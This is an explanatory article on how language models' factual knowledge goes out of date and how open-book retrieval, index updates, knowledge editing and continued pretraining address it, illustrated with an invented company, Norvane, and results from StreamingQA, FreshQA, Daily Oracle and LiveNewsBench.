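# Open-book question answering as an alternative to updating a language model's weights

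## How a language model's knowledge goes out of date

A large language model is a program that continues text one piece at a time. Training on trillions of words stores facts in its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine what it writes, so it can answer many questions without being given anything to read. Those facts extend only to roughly the date when the developer stopped collecting text, so they don't reflect later changes, such as a company's new chief executive or a new law. Getting current answers requires either changing the weights, by correcting single facts or training the model further on newer text, or giving the model current text to read. In open-book question answering, software fetches passages on the subject of a factual question, and the model writes its answer from the question and those passages.

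### What training leaves in the weights

Most of a model's factual knowledge comes from pretraining, a long process of learning to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) in a text. The training program gives the model the opening of a passage, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might follow. The program then computes a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the token that actually follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that penalty. It repeats this for each token until the text runs out.

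Suppose the chief executive of an invented company, Norvane, is Ito, and the training text contains sentences such as "The chief executive of Norvane is Ito". If the model at first gives "Ito" a probability of 1% as the last word, the penalty is 4.6; once repeated examples have raised the probability to 90%, the penalty is 0.1. The training program changes a very large number of weights by tiny amounts and never writes an entry that pairs Norvane with Ito. The same weights also affect how the model continues unrelated sentences. The facts that a model can state from its weights alone, with nothing supplied to read, are its parametric knowledge.

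A language model is trained on far more text than its weights could hold word for word. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, give the training budget of Llama 3.1 8B, an openly downloadable model with eight billion weights, as about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 tokens for each weight. What a model retains depends a lot on repetition. Kaddour, Harris and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models*, describe an experiment by Lee and colleagues on C4, a large collection of web pages in which one 61-word sequence occurred 61,036 times. More than 1% of the tokens that a model produced without any prompt belonged to sequences memorized from the collection, and removing near-duplicates from the training text cut that rate tenfold. The experiment concerns verbatim copying, which is cruder than knowing a fact,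 but it fits the general picture. A model may not reliably learn about a company that appears on only a handful of pages, yet it can still produce a plausible-sounding name when someone asks who runs it.

Suppose Norvane's board replaces Ito with Lee after the developer has finished collecting text. The weights don't change, so the model still gives "Ito" a probability of 90%. That probability doesn't show whether the answer is out of date.

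### The knowledge cutoff

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training text contains little or nothing. Developers publish this date, which always precedes the model's release because training and testing take months. The cutoffs in the table below come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* and *Claude Fable 5.1* and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and *GPT-4o*. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports the debut of GPT-6 Astra, at first for a limited set of organizations, and OpenAI's list of upcoming retirements gives the shutdown date for GPT-4o.

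| Model | Knowledge cutoff | Release | End of service | Age of the knowledge by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | June 9, 2026 | Not before June 9, 2027 | At least 16 months |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | September 1, 2026 | Not before September 1, 2027 | At least 14 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 30, 2026 | September 3, 2026 | No date announced | Open |
| GPT-4o | October 1, 2023 | 2024 | January 14, 2027 | 39 months |

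The newest models are therefore two to four months out of date when they are released, and more than a year out of date before they are retired. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists the same June 2026 cutoff for Claude Fable 5.2 as for its predecessor, 5.1, and the company's *Model deprecations* schedules 5.2 to stay in service until at least November 9, 2027. Older and cheaper models lag much further. Claude Haiku 4.5 is still in service in December 2026, although Anthropic considers its knowledge reliable only up to February 2025.

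A single date doesn't fully describe a model's cutoff. Anthropic distinguishes the training data cutoff, where the text ends, from the "reliable knowledge cutoff", the last date up to which users can expect the model to know events fully and dependably. The two are five months apart for Haiku 4.5, whose training text ran to July 2025 according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* The gap probably exists because people keep writing about an event long after it happens, so the training text has less coverage of the last months before the cutoff. In *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), Google DeepMind gives the model's cutoff as March 2026 but warns that in some domains its knowledge may stop at January 2025, so it may know about one event but not another from the same week.

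Releases now come quickly, but waiting for the next model is still too slow for users who ask who runs Norvane this week. Anthropic went from a January cutoff to a June cutoff within a single summer, yet each new model starts months behind. The public web will also never include an organization's private documents. Moving a working product to a new model takes effort too, and OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests through the old and new models and compare the outputs before they switch.

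### Closed-book and open-book answers

The terms "closed-book" and "open-book" come from examinations. In closed-book question answering, the model receives only the question and answers from its parametric knowledge. Asked who runs Norvane, it answers "Ito". In open-book question answering, the model also receives passages that a search component has fetched. If one of them is a press release announcing Lee's appointment, the model can answer "Lee" even though its weights have not changed.

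The general technique is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Its parts are an index, which is the searchable store of passages; a retriever, which ranks the passages by their relevance to the question; and a reader (many papers say "generator"), which is the language model that writes the answer. The retriever may search a company's own files or the whole web. The reader is the same kind of model as in a closed-book system, so its weights still encode "Ito" even when the retrieved passage contains "Lee". Researchers call this disagreement a knowledge conflict. An open-book answer can therefore be wrong because the press release never reached the reader, or because the reader had it but answered from memory.

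### Three remedies in outline

Developers could train a new model from scratch on newer text, but doing so for every changed fact would cost too much. Kaddour and colleagues wrote in 2023 that a single pretraining run can require up to hundreds of thousands of compute hours and millions of dollars. They also note that OpenAI found a bug that had left test questions in the training text of GPT-3, its 2020 model, but could not afford to retrain the model and worked around the problem. Training runs have grown since then. Axios reports that OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs, the processors that do the training arithmetic, for GPT-6 Astra. The practical remedies for outdated knowledge therefore all start from a model that has already been trained.

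An index update adds, replaces or deletes passages in the store without training anything. If someone at Norvane replaces the page that names Ito with the press release that names Lee, the retriever can find the press release as soon as the store has processed it. Anyone can inspect or reverse the change. The update doesn't affect closed-book answers, which still name Ito.

Knowledge editing changes a model so that it states one new fact, usually through a small computed change to its weights. For Norvane, the edit should make the model complete "The chief executive of Norvane is" with "Lee". The edited model should also give the new answer to "Who runs Norvane?" and answer questions about other companies as it did before. These two goals are harder to achieve, and neither follows automatically from the first change, because every weight contributes to many facts. Experiments are needed to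 measure how well current methods achieve them.

Continued pretraining, or continual pretraining, resumes next-word training on text from after the cutoff. The model might train on a year of newer web pages, some of which name Lee, and its weights shift toward whatever that text repeats, without anyone selecting particular facts to teach. These runs are tiny compared with the original training. Öncel and colleagues used one machine with eight GPUs to train on a 6-billion-token selection of web pages and a broader one of 40 billion, about 0.04% and 0.27% of the tokens used to train Llama 3.1 8B. A long-standing concern is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier knowledge or skill through later training. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) reduces the resources needed for further training by freezing the original weights and training only a small addition to them. At rank 16, a 4,096 by 4,096 block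 of about 16.8 million weights gets an addition with only 131,072 trainable numbers.

Of the three remedies, editing and further training require either a model whose weights the user holds or a developer who offers training as a service. Such services are becoming less available. OpenAI supports two open-book tools, web search and file search, for GPT-6 Astra, but it does not support fine-tuning, which is further training on a customer's own examples. On January 6, 2027, it will stop the last of its self-serve customers from starting new fine-tuning jobs on its older models. For most people who rent a commercial model, an index update is the only remedy they can carry out themselves. The choice between updating an index and changing the weights is open mainly to developers and to users of openly downloadable models.

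### How researchers score the answers

Experiments on these remedies mostly compare a short answer with a reference answer, here "Lee", and a few measures recur.

- Exact match is 1 if the answer is the same as the reference once capitals, punctuation and articles are out of the way, and 0 otherwise. Example: "lee." scores 1, and "It is Lee" scores 0.
- F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision P (the share of the answer's words that are in the reference) with recall R (the share of the reference's words that are in the answer) as 2PR/(P + R). Example: "chief executive Lee" has P = 1/3 and R = 1, so F1 is 0.5.
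- Recall@k is the share of questions for which a passage holding the answer is among the top k that the retriever returns. Example: if the press release about Lee ranks third, the question counts as a success for recall@5 and a failure for recall@1.

Exact match can mark a correct answer wrong because it is written as a full sentence, while F1 can give a wrong answer a fairly high score. If the reference answer is "Lee", the answer "not Lee" scores 0.67 because one of its two words matches. Recall@k measures only the retriever. With a recall@5 of 0.9, the reader still has to find the answer among five passages and use it, so the share of correct answers may be well below 90%.

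Öncel and colleagues also use F1 to score true/false and multiple-choice questions. They compute an F1 for each possible answer and average them, a measure known as macro-F1, because some answers are much more common than others. If "false" is right for 80 of 100 true/false questions, a model that always answers "false" has an accuracy of 80%. Its F1 is 0.89 for "false" but 0 for "true", so its macro-F1 is only 0.44.

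### New, replaced and unchanged facts

A score also depends on the kind of fact the questions ask about. Some facts are about new things. If Norvane founds a subsidiary after the cutoff, the weights contain nothing about it, so a passage describing it has no old answer to overcome. Replaced facts, such as Lee's appointment, are harder because the model would confidently give the old answer from its weights, and old pages naming Ito may well remain in the index alongside the new one. Other facts, such as the city where Norvane has its head office, have not changed, and the model has to keep answering questions about them correctly after the update.

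Updating the index leaves the model's weights as they were, so it cannot damage the unchanged facts stored there, though a misleading passage can still lead to a wrong open-book answer. Editing and continued pretraining can damage unchanged facts because they alter weights that those facts depend on. Testing the model only on questions about Lee would miss this damage to other facts.

Many tests sort questions only by date. Öncel and colleagues use Daily Oracle, a collection of questions that Dai and colleagues generate from each day's news, and split it at each model's cutoff. Questions from before the cutoff test whether the model keeps old knowledge. Questions from after it cover both new facts and updated ones, so a gain there could come from either or both. Within each group, the researchers measure acquisition, the share of questions that go from wrong to right after further training,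 and forgetting, the share that go from right to wrong. Acquisition minus forgetting equals the change in accuracy. If a model answers 60 of 100 old questions correctly before the training and 62 afterwards, it may have gained two answers and lost none, or gained ten and lost eight.

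## How an open-book system answers a question and takes in a new fact

Most systems that can answer from a newly added document, such as Norvane's press release about Lee, still follow the outline of a 2020 design. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) named the technique. Its system connected a trained retriever and a copy of Wikipedia to a reader with 400 million weights.

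### Cutting, encoding and storing the documents

The software first cuts each document into passages, because most of a long article has nothing to do with any one question. There is no standard passage length. Lewis and colleagues cut the December 2018 edition of Wikipedia into 21 million blocks of 100 words. Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *REALM*, allowed up to 288 word fragments per passage and got about 13 million passages from the same month's Wikipedia. Liška, Kočiský and colleagues (2022), in *StreamingQA*, cut 14 years of news articles into 47.6 million passages of six sentences. Cutting can separate a sentence from the context it needs. If a passage begins at "The company has appointed Lee", the name "Norvane" may be in the previous passage. Izacard and Grave (2020), in *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering*, gave their reader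 the document's title with every passage, which partly fixes this.

A fairly small neural network called an encoder then converts each passage into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers. Liška and colleagues use 768 numbers per passage. At four bytes per number, their 47.6 million passages need about 146 gigabytes for the embeddings alone, but embeddings compress well. *Atlas* (Izacard, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) used compression to cut its memory requirement fivefold with comparable accuracy.

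The index consists of the passages, their embeddings and a structure for searching them. Lewis and colleagues built theirs with FAISS, a software library for this purpose, which links each embedding to some of its neighbors. A search follows these links to better and better matches instead of comparing the question with all 21 million passages. This makes the search faster, but it sometimes misses the best match.

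For Norvane, the software takes in the new fact by running the encoder over the press release and adding the result to the index. It removes the old page by deleting its text and embedding. Replacing the encoder takes much more work because embeddings from different encoders are not comparable, so the software has to recompute all of them. Izacard and colleagues estimated that recomputing an index of 37 million passages after every 1,000 training steps would add about 30% to the computation needed for training. Lewis and colleagues avoided this recomputation by freezing the passage encoder and training only the reader and a separate question encoder.

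### Finding passages for a question

The question encoder converts the question into a list of the same length. The retriever scores each passage by the inner product of the two lists, multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. With lists of only two numbers, "Who runs Norvane?" might become (1, 2), the press release (1, 0.5), the old page about Ito (0.6, 0.2) and a page about the staff canteen (0.2, −0.1). The press release scores 1 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2.0, the old page 1.0 and the canteen page 0. If k, the number of passages to fetch, is 2, the retriever fetches the press release and the old page.

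Older search engines compare words instead. The standard formula, BM25, scores a passage by the words it shares with the question, giving more weight to words that few passages contain. It needs no training and works well when the question contains a rare name, but it has trouble when the question and passage use different words for the same thing, such as "runs" and "chief executive". *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020), which introduced the retriever that Lewis and colleagues used, showed that embeddings can beat keyword search on general factual questions. When Lewis and colleagues replaced their retriever with BM25, exact match on Natural Questions, a test made from real Google searches, fell from 44.0% to 31.8%. BM25 did slightly better on a fact-checking test, 75.1% to 74.5%, perhaps because the claims in that test mostly concern named people and things.

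Some systems add a reranking step. The software computes each passage's embedding before anyone asks a question, so the embedding can't be tailored to that question. A reranker is a slower model that processes the question and one passage together and gives the pair a new score. Running it on millions of passages would take far too long, so it only reorders a shortlist. Reranking isn't always necessary for a good score. Lewis and colleagues' system, which had no reranker, scored 44.5% on Natural Questions, compared with 41.5% for an earlier system that used one.

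### What the reader receives

In the simplest arrangement, software puts the passages in the prompt, followed by the question. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (Singh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this with the top five passages, found with a recent embedding model and a FAISS index. This is the 2020 pipeline with newer components.

A passage often doesn't reveal when it was written, and "The chief executive of Norvane is Ito" looks just as current as the press release. Systems that answer questions about changing facts therefore supply dates. Liška and colleagues put the publication date at the start of each article and begin each question with a phrase such as "Today is Wednesday, May 6, 2020." They also trained their retriever on text that included both dates. *FreshLLMs* (2023) describes a fuller prompt for use with Google Search. It lists the source, date, title and a snippet for every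 result, and sorts the results from oldest to newest to draw the model toward recent evidence. A few worked examples in the prompt show how to reason from such a list to the most up-to-date answer. In commercial products, the search service can supply the date. According to *Web search tool*, Anthropic's documentation for the search function that developers can turn on for Claude, each result includes the time when the site last changed.

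For Norvane, the prompt would contain last year's page and then the press release, each with its date, followed by today's date and the question. The reader then has enough information to choose Lee, but it may not do so.

### The answer as a weighted sum over passages

The system of Lewis and colleagues didn't paste the passages together. Its reader processed the question with one passage at a time, and the system then combined the results:

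p(answer | question) ≈ Σ p(passage | question) × p(answer | question, passage)

The system calculates the probability of an answer by summing p(passage | question) × p(answer | question, passage) over the top k passages. The retriever computes the first term with a softmax, which raises e to the power of each passage's score and divides by the total. The reader model computes the second term.

For Norvane, the scores 2.0 and 1.0 become e² = 7.39 and e¹ = 2.72. Dividing by their total, 10.11, gives the press release a weight of 0.73 and the old page 0.27. Suppose the reader answers "Lee" with probability 0.9 when it has the press release and 0.05 when it has the old page. The system's probability for "Lee" is then 0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.05 = 0.67. Before anyone added the press release, the old page had all the weight and the probability was 0.05. If the reader's probabilities for "Ito" are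 the same two numbers the other way round, the formula gives these results:

| Passages the reader works from | Probability of "Lee" | Probability of "Ito" |
|---|---|---|
| Old page only | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Press release and old page | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Press release only | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Press release and three old pages, each scoring 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Adding the press release is enough to change the answer here, and deleting the old page makes the new answer more probable. The last row shows that several outdated pages can together outweigh one current page that scores higher than any of them, because the formula sums over all retrieved pages and does not account for their dates.

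The same formula can train the retriever without anyone marking which passage is the right one. Guu and colleagues worked out how a single training step changes a passage's score. The push is proportional to

p(passage | question) × [p(answer | question, passage) / p(answer | question) − 1]

where "answer" means the correct answer. With "Lee" as the correct answer, the press release gets 0.73 × (0.9/0.67 − 1) = 0.25 and the old page gets 0.27 × (0.05/0.67 − 1) = −0.25. A passage moves up if it makes the correct answer more likely than the current mixture does, and down if it makes it less likely.

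Lewis and colleagues also tried a version that recomputes the weighted sum for every token, so that one answer can draw on several passages. When writing a quiz question about Ernest Hemingway, the system gave more weight to one passage as it began the title "A Farewell to Arms" and to another as it began "The Sun Also Rises". The weights evened out after the first token of each title. The reader could finish the titles from knowledge stored in its parameters, and the passages had mainly determined which title came next.

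### Reading all the passages at once

A reader that processes each passage separately can't compare passages, so it can't detect that the press release is dated later than the old page. It also does poorly on multi-hop questions, which require combining two or more facts, when the facts are in different passages.

Izacard and Grave changed this with a design called Fusion-in-Decoder. The encoder, which is the first half of the reader, still processes each passage separately, together with the question. The second half, the decoder, then draws on all the processed passages at once to write the answer. Encoding the passages separately saves computation because the encoder compares every token with every other token in the same text. For 100 passages of 250 tokens, it makes about 6 million comparisons if it takes them one by one, and 625 million if it takes them as one long text.

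Fusion-in-Decoder scored 48.2% on Natural Questions with a reader of 220 million weights. The reader of Lewis and colleagues, which was almost twice the size, scored 44.5%. Some of the gain comes from reading more passages. Fusion-in-Decoder used 100, and going from 10 to 100 improved its results by about 3.5% on Natural Questions and 6% on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions. With a larger reader of 770 million weights and ordinary BM25 search, it scored 44.1% on Natural Questions, well above the 36.6% of T5, a closed-book model with 11 billion weights.

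Today's models accept much longer prompts, and most systems give the reader all the retrieved passages in one text, as Singh and colleagues do. The formula of Lewis and colleagues shows how much each passage contributed to the answer, but a reader that takes all the passages together provides no such breakdown. Depending on its training and the prompt, it may not favor the newer passage, which is a serious problem when old and new passages disagree.

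### Swapping the index

Three systems from 2020 to 2022 showed that a model's answers can change with its index. The first, REALM, from Guu and colleagues at Google, was pretrained to fill in blanked-out words using retrieved Wikipedia passages, and it answered questions by copying a stretch of text from a passage. With 330 million weights it scored 40.4% on Natural Questions, while the closed-book T5, about 30 times as large, scored 34.5%. A few months later Lewis and colleagues replaced the copying with a reader that writes freely. Their system correctly answered 11.8% of the Natural Questions items for which no retrieved passage contained the answer, where a copying system would score zero. Atlas combined an 11-billion-weight Fusion-in-Decoder reader with a retriever trained alongside it. After 64 example questions it scored 42.4%, almost three points more than PaLM, a closed-book model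 with 540 billion weights.

All three teams tested changing the index without changing the weights. Guu and colleagues took a model trained with the 2018 Wikipedia and gave it the January 2020 edition instead. The model now ranked "Lawrence" first to fill the gap in "Jennifer ___ formed the production company Excellent Cadaver", because Wikipedia had gained a page about the company in 2019. For the prime minister of the United Kingdom, it answered "Thatcher" with either edition, some three decades after Margaret Thatcher left office. Guu and colleagues suspect that Wikipedia mentions Thatcher so often that the model had stored the name in its weights. This is an early example of a knowledge conflict in which a model answered from its weights rather than from the index.

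Lewis and colleagues went beyond single examples and ran a test on 82 political offices, such as the presidency of Peru, whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018. They asked the same trained system "Who is" followed by the office, once with the 2016 Wikipedia as its index and once with the 2018 edition, and compared the answers with the office-holders of both years.

Izacard and colleagues tested the same idea on 806 fill-in-the-blank questions whose answers differed between 2017 and 2020, such as which football club Theo Walcott plays for. They trained Atlas on other questions of this kind with the 2017 answers, then replaced its 2017 copy of Wikipedia with a 2020 copy.

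| Index and expected answers | Lewis and colleagues, 2016 and 2018 | Izacard and colleagues, 2017 and 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Old index, old answers | 70% | 57.7% |
| New index, new answers | 68% | 53.1% |
| New index, old answers | 12% | 10.2% |
| Old index, new answers | 4% | 1.5% |

In both tests, the answers changed with the index. The difference between 70% and 68% is one or two questions out of 82, so exchanging the index did not measurably reduce the accuracy of Lewis and colleagues' system. Izacard and colleagues also trained T5 on the 2017 answers without an index, and it got 12.1% of the 2017 questions and 2.9% of the 2020 questions right. With a new index, the two systems still gave the old answers 12% and 10.2% of the time, probably in part because some pages still mention the previous office-holder or club.

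The tests were easier than real use in one respect, because replacing the whole encyclopedia removes most of the old statements, whereas a company that adds a press release usually keeps its old pages. Even with the right index, about three in ten answers about world leaders were wrong, which suggests limits in the retriever or the reader that updating the index won't fix. All 82 offices had changed hands, so the test didn't measure accuracy on unchanged facts.

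A newer index also isn't better for every question. Izacard and colleagues trained and tested Atlas on Natural Questions with five editions of Wikipedia. It scored highest, 64.0%, with the December 2018 edition, which dates from close to the time when Google users typed the questions. With the December 2021 edition it scored 59.6%. One question asks when Ireland last beat England at Twickenham. The reference answer is 2018, but Ireland won there again in 2022, so the test counts an up-to-date answer as wrong. How well an updated index keeps up with a continuous stream of news is harder to measure and needs tests in which every question has a date.

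### Models that run their own searches

All the systems described so far search once, using the user's question as the query. This works poorly for a question like where Norvane's chief executive worked before joining the company. The answer is in a profile of Lee that may not mention Norvane, and a system has to identify Lee as the chief executive before it can search for Lee by name.

The remedy is to let the model write its own queries and search again after it has the results. Lewis and colleagues' successors first got models to do this through instructions and examples in the prompt, and more recent work trains them for it, according to the short history in *Search-E1* (2026). Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, describe a loop that much of the later work builds on:

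1. The program gives the model the question and tells it to reason first, and to write a search query between two special markers if it lacks some knowledge.
2. The model writes until it completes a query or an answer, and the program stops it there.
3. If the model wrote a query, the program runs the search and appends the top three passages to the text so far.
4. The model continues from this longer text, so its next query can use what the last search found.
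5. The loop ends when the model gives an answer or reaches the maximum number of actions. If it writes neither a query nor an answer, the program inserts the sentence "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." and lets it go on.

In the Norvane case, the model might first search for "Norvane chief executive" and get the press release, then search for "Lee career before Norvane" and answer from the profile.

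Jin and colleagues trained the model by reinforcement learning. The model attempted many questions and received a reward when its final answer exactly matched the reference, and training adjusted its weights to make rewarded behavior more likely. They calculated the weight updates only from text the model had written, leaving out the retrieved passages. When the passages were included, the average score over seven question sets fell from 43.1% to 34.3%. Although this training changes the weights, its purpose is to teach the model to search, and the facts still come from the index.

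The trained loop averaged 43.1% with Qwen2.5-7B, an openly downloadable model with seven billion weights, compared with 30.4% for an untrained model of the same size that searched once. Both searched the 2018 Wikipedia and retrieved three passages per search. Multi-hop questions gained most in relative terms. On MuSiQue, a set of such questions, the score rose from 5.8% to 19.6%. IRCoT, an earlier method that prompts an untrained model to alternate between reasoning and searching, averaged 23.9%, below the single search. A model that Jin and colleagues trained with the same kind of reward but without a search engine reached 27.6%. The gain therefore required both training and searching, at least in a model this small. Larger models may need less help.

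Three papers vary parts of this loop. *LOTAPO* (2026) restricts each call of the model to one action, either a search or an answer. In *IG-Search* (2026), the model writes a short summary of the useful evidence after every search, and the number of searches is not fixed in advance. *Learning to Program Retrievals* (2026) observes that in existing methods the model usually controls only the query's wording, while the retriever, the number of candidates and the processing of results stay the same for every question. Its model learns to compose these steps too.

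Commercial systems work in much the same way. According to Anthropic, Claude typically searches one to three times for a single fact and can search ten times or more for a comparison. Newer versions of the search tool let Claude write and run code that filters the results to keep irrelevant text out of the prompt. Developers pay $10 per 1,000 searches and can limit the number of searches. They also pay for the text that the searches return, which counts as input again each time the model continues from it.

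A system that always searches gives every new passage a chance to affect the answer, but when the model chooses whether to search, that chance also depends on its weights. Claude searches for news, prices and details about organizations or people that might have changed, and answers directly when it takes a fact to be settled. It should therefore search when asked about Norvane's chief executive. If the model mistakes a changed fact for a settled one, it answers from its parametric knowledge and doesn't use the updated index. Developers can reduce this risk by telling the model to search more readily, though it will then run more unnecessary searches.

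## When updating the passage collection is enough

Swapping one edition of Wikipedia for another changes a system's answers, but it doesn't show whether the same reader can keep answering well through a year of news. Liška and colleagues built StreamingQA in 2022 to measure this. They kept the index current and compared the answers of systems with older and newer readers. Updating the passages is enough if an old reader does as well as a new one, and in their results it nearly did.

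### A year of news with a reader from 2019

StreamingQA draws on about 11 million dated English news articles from 2007 to 2020. Each test question has a date in 2020, the day an imagined user asks it. People wrote 8,758 of the questions and a language model generated another 27,620. A question stayed in the set only if three annotators agreed that it was factual and unambiguous. About half of the questions are "recent", meaning that they concern an article from the month before the question date. One of these, dated February 24, 2020, asks how many countries had committed to net zero emissions by that day. The other half can concern articles from as far back as 2007.

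The researchers trained a language model of 448 million weights on the articles up to the end of 2019. They left one copy unchanged and fine-tuned another month by month on the 2020 articles, about 100,000 per month. They also trained a model from scratch on everything up to the end of 2020. Retraining took 200,000 steps, while one month of fine-tuning took 10,000. Each model answered the questions closed-book and also served as the reader in an open-book system like that of Lewis and colleagues. A second open-book system, Fusion-in-Decoder, used a T5 reader prepared in the same three ways. The retriever was trained only on questions dated 2019 or earlier.

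The table gives F1 on the recent questions. The open-book rows are for Fusion-in-Decoder, the stronger of the two systems.

| System | Generated questions | Human-written questions |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book, stale | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Closed-book, fine-tuned monthly | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Closed-book, retrained | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Open-book, stale reader, index one quarter behind | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Open-book, stale reader, current index | 0.57 | 0.38 |
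| Open-book, fine-tuned reader, current index | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Open-book, retrained reader, current index | 0.57 | 0.40 |

Adding the latest quarter's articles to the index raised F1 by 0.22 on the generated questions and 0.15 on the human-written ones. Fine-tuning the reader as well added only 0.02 and 0.03, so the index update accounted for 93% and 85% of the combined gain. Its share was smaller in the system modeled on Lewis and colleagues'. Updating the index there raised F1 on generated questions from 0.25 to 0.34, monthly fine-tuning added nothing, and fully retraining the reader brought the score to 0.37.

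Later additions to the index did very little harm to earlier answers. After the index had grown by three more quarters, Fusion-in-Decoder with the stale reader still scored 0.55 on recent generated questions, and its score on questions about older news did not fall. The closed-book model showed mild forgetting, scoring about 5% below the retrained model on older news after several more rounds of monthly fine-tuning.

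### What the newer reader added

Liška and colleagues also gave the reader the gold passage, the one the question was written from, instead of the retriever's results. This separates search errors from reading errors.

| F1 on recent questions | Stale reader | Fine-tuned reader | Person with the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated, retrieved passages | 0.562 | 0.578 | |
| Generated, gold passage | 0.727 | 0.733 | 0.774 |
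| Human-written, retrieved passages | 0.380 | 0.414 | |
| Human-written, gold passage | 0.568 | 0.572 | 0.745 |

Given the right passage, the stale reader scored within 0.006 of the updated one. The updated reader did better mainly when the retriever made mistakes, presumably because the reader could fall back on what it had learned from the 2020 articles. In this experiment, fine-tuning mostly made up for poor retrieval, and a better retriever might have made it unnecessary. The stale reader scored 0.17 to 0.19 higher with gold passages than with retrieved ones, a far larger difference than any gain from changing the reader's weights.

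Which update helps more also depends on how often a name appears in the news. In the closed-book test, F1 was about 0.10 higher for questions with the most frequent names than for those with the rarest. In retrieval, recall@1 was 5 points lower for frequent names, because more similar articles compete with the right one. Updating the index therefore helps most with obscure subjects, and updating the weights helps most with famous ones. For a small company like Norvane, nearly all the improvement comes from updating the index.

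Training the retriever with dates raised its recall@20 on recent generated questions from 43% to 57% and cut the median gap between the publication dates of the retrieved and gold articles from 1,101 days to 41. For questions from the last quarter of 2020, the retrieved articles clustered in that quarter, but there was still a smaller cluster in the last quarter of 2019, perhaps because the retriever sometimes matched the month but not the year. Dates did not help with questions about older news, and Liška and colleagues suspect that the retriever confuses the date a question is asked with the time the question is about.

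All this comes from small models and a single year. The researchers also left out the harder case of replaced facts.

### FreshQA and RealTime QA

Two other early tests used much larger models and live web search. *FreshLLMs* introduced FreshQA, a set of 600 human-written questions whose answers the maintainers update. Some answers change within a year, some over several years and some never. Other questions have a false premise, such as which round Novak Djokovic lost in at the 2022 Australian Open, where he was not allowed to play. On April 26, 2023, the researchers put the 500 test questions to GPT-4, whose training text mostly ended in 2021, with and without Google results in the prompt. Under their strict grading, an answer got no credit if it contained any false or outdated statement.

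| Type of question | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with search results |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changes within a year | 12.0% | 59.2% |
| Answer changes over several years | 4.0% | 77.6% |
| Answer never changes | 64.3% | 94.4% |
| False premise | 33.9% | 71.0% |
| All questions | 28.6% | 75.6% |

The strict grading exaggerates the gain somewhat, because GPT-4 often refused to answer or warned that its information might be old, and such answers usually got no credit. When the graders judged only the main answer, search results added 31 points instead of 47. The improvement is large either way, and it extended to facts that never change. Accuracy rose from 61.4% with one search result to 77.6% with fifteen. Even so, four in ten answers about the fastest-changing facts were wrong or contained an error.

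Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *RealTime QA*, took about 30 multiple-choice questions a week from news quizzes by CNN, USA Today and The Week, and tested their systems on them that same week. They collected 1,470 questions between June 2022 and June 2023. GPT-3 chose the right option 44.9% of the time from memory and 66.5% of the time with five fresh news articles. When it had to write the answer itself, the articles raised its exact-match score from 15.3% to 34.6%. Members of the team scored 96.7% on a sample of the multiple-choice questions using Google, so the answers were easy to find, and much of the remaining gap came from the system.

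### Daily Oracle: accuracy that falls even with retrieval

*Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2024) seems at first to contradict these results. Its Daily Oracle dataset contains 31,510 true/false and multiple-choice questions on the news of 2020 to 2024. Each asks about an event before it happens, such as which state's health officials would report the second known human case of bird flu in the US. Over the five years, the average accuracy of eight models answering closed-book fell from 64.7% to 50.7%, about the same as guessing, on the true/false questions and from 58.3% to 51.7% on the multiple-choice ones.

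Dai and colleagues gave models the five best-matching news articles for each question, found with BM25. Recent articles improved the answers, but accuracy still declined over time. For Llama-3-8B, whose training text ended in March 2023, articles from before that date sometimes made the answers worse than having no articles. They conclude that models need continual updates to their weights.

The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the retriever could search only articles published up to the day before the event. The passages usually didn't contain the outcome, so the model had to forecast it. For events before its training cutoff, though, the model could have read the outcome in training. Accuracy would therefore drop after the cutoff even with a flawless retriever. The results do show that retrieval can't supply information that hasn't been published yet.

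Dai and colleagues ran a better test of retrieval by supplying the article that reports the outcome. Accuracy then approached 90%, but for most models it still declined over the years. They attribute the decline to outdated representations in the weights, though memory may also explain some of it. When a model misreads an article about an event from before its cutoff, it can still answer correctly from its weights, which it can't do for later events. Whatever the cause, the decline is small compared with the gain from having the article. Training on newer web text also improves results on these questions, by an average of 0.043 in macro-F1 across the six small models in Öncel and colleagues' study.

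### Live questions in 2026

Newer models can answer many FreshQA questions without retrieval. *LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026) tested models on the latest version of FreshQA without internet access. Gemini 3 Pro answered 74.3% correctly, about the same as GPT-4 with Google in 2023. Even on the fastest-changing questions, GPT-5.2 answered 47.4% correctly. The wording of the questions stays fixed and many answers change slowly, so newer training text eventually covers them. A test of retrieval therefore needs new questions regularly.

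LiveNewsBench generates its questions automatically from recent news. The version Zhang and colleagues report on has 200 human-checked questions about events in November and December 2025. Each question requires information from several articles. A model may run up to five searches and open up to five pages.

| Model | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 10.0% | 84.5% |
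| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.0% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.5% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.5% | 49.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 14.0% | 48.0% |
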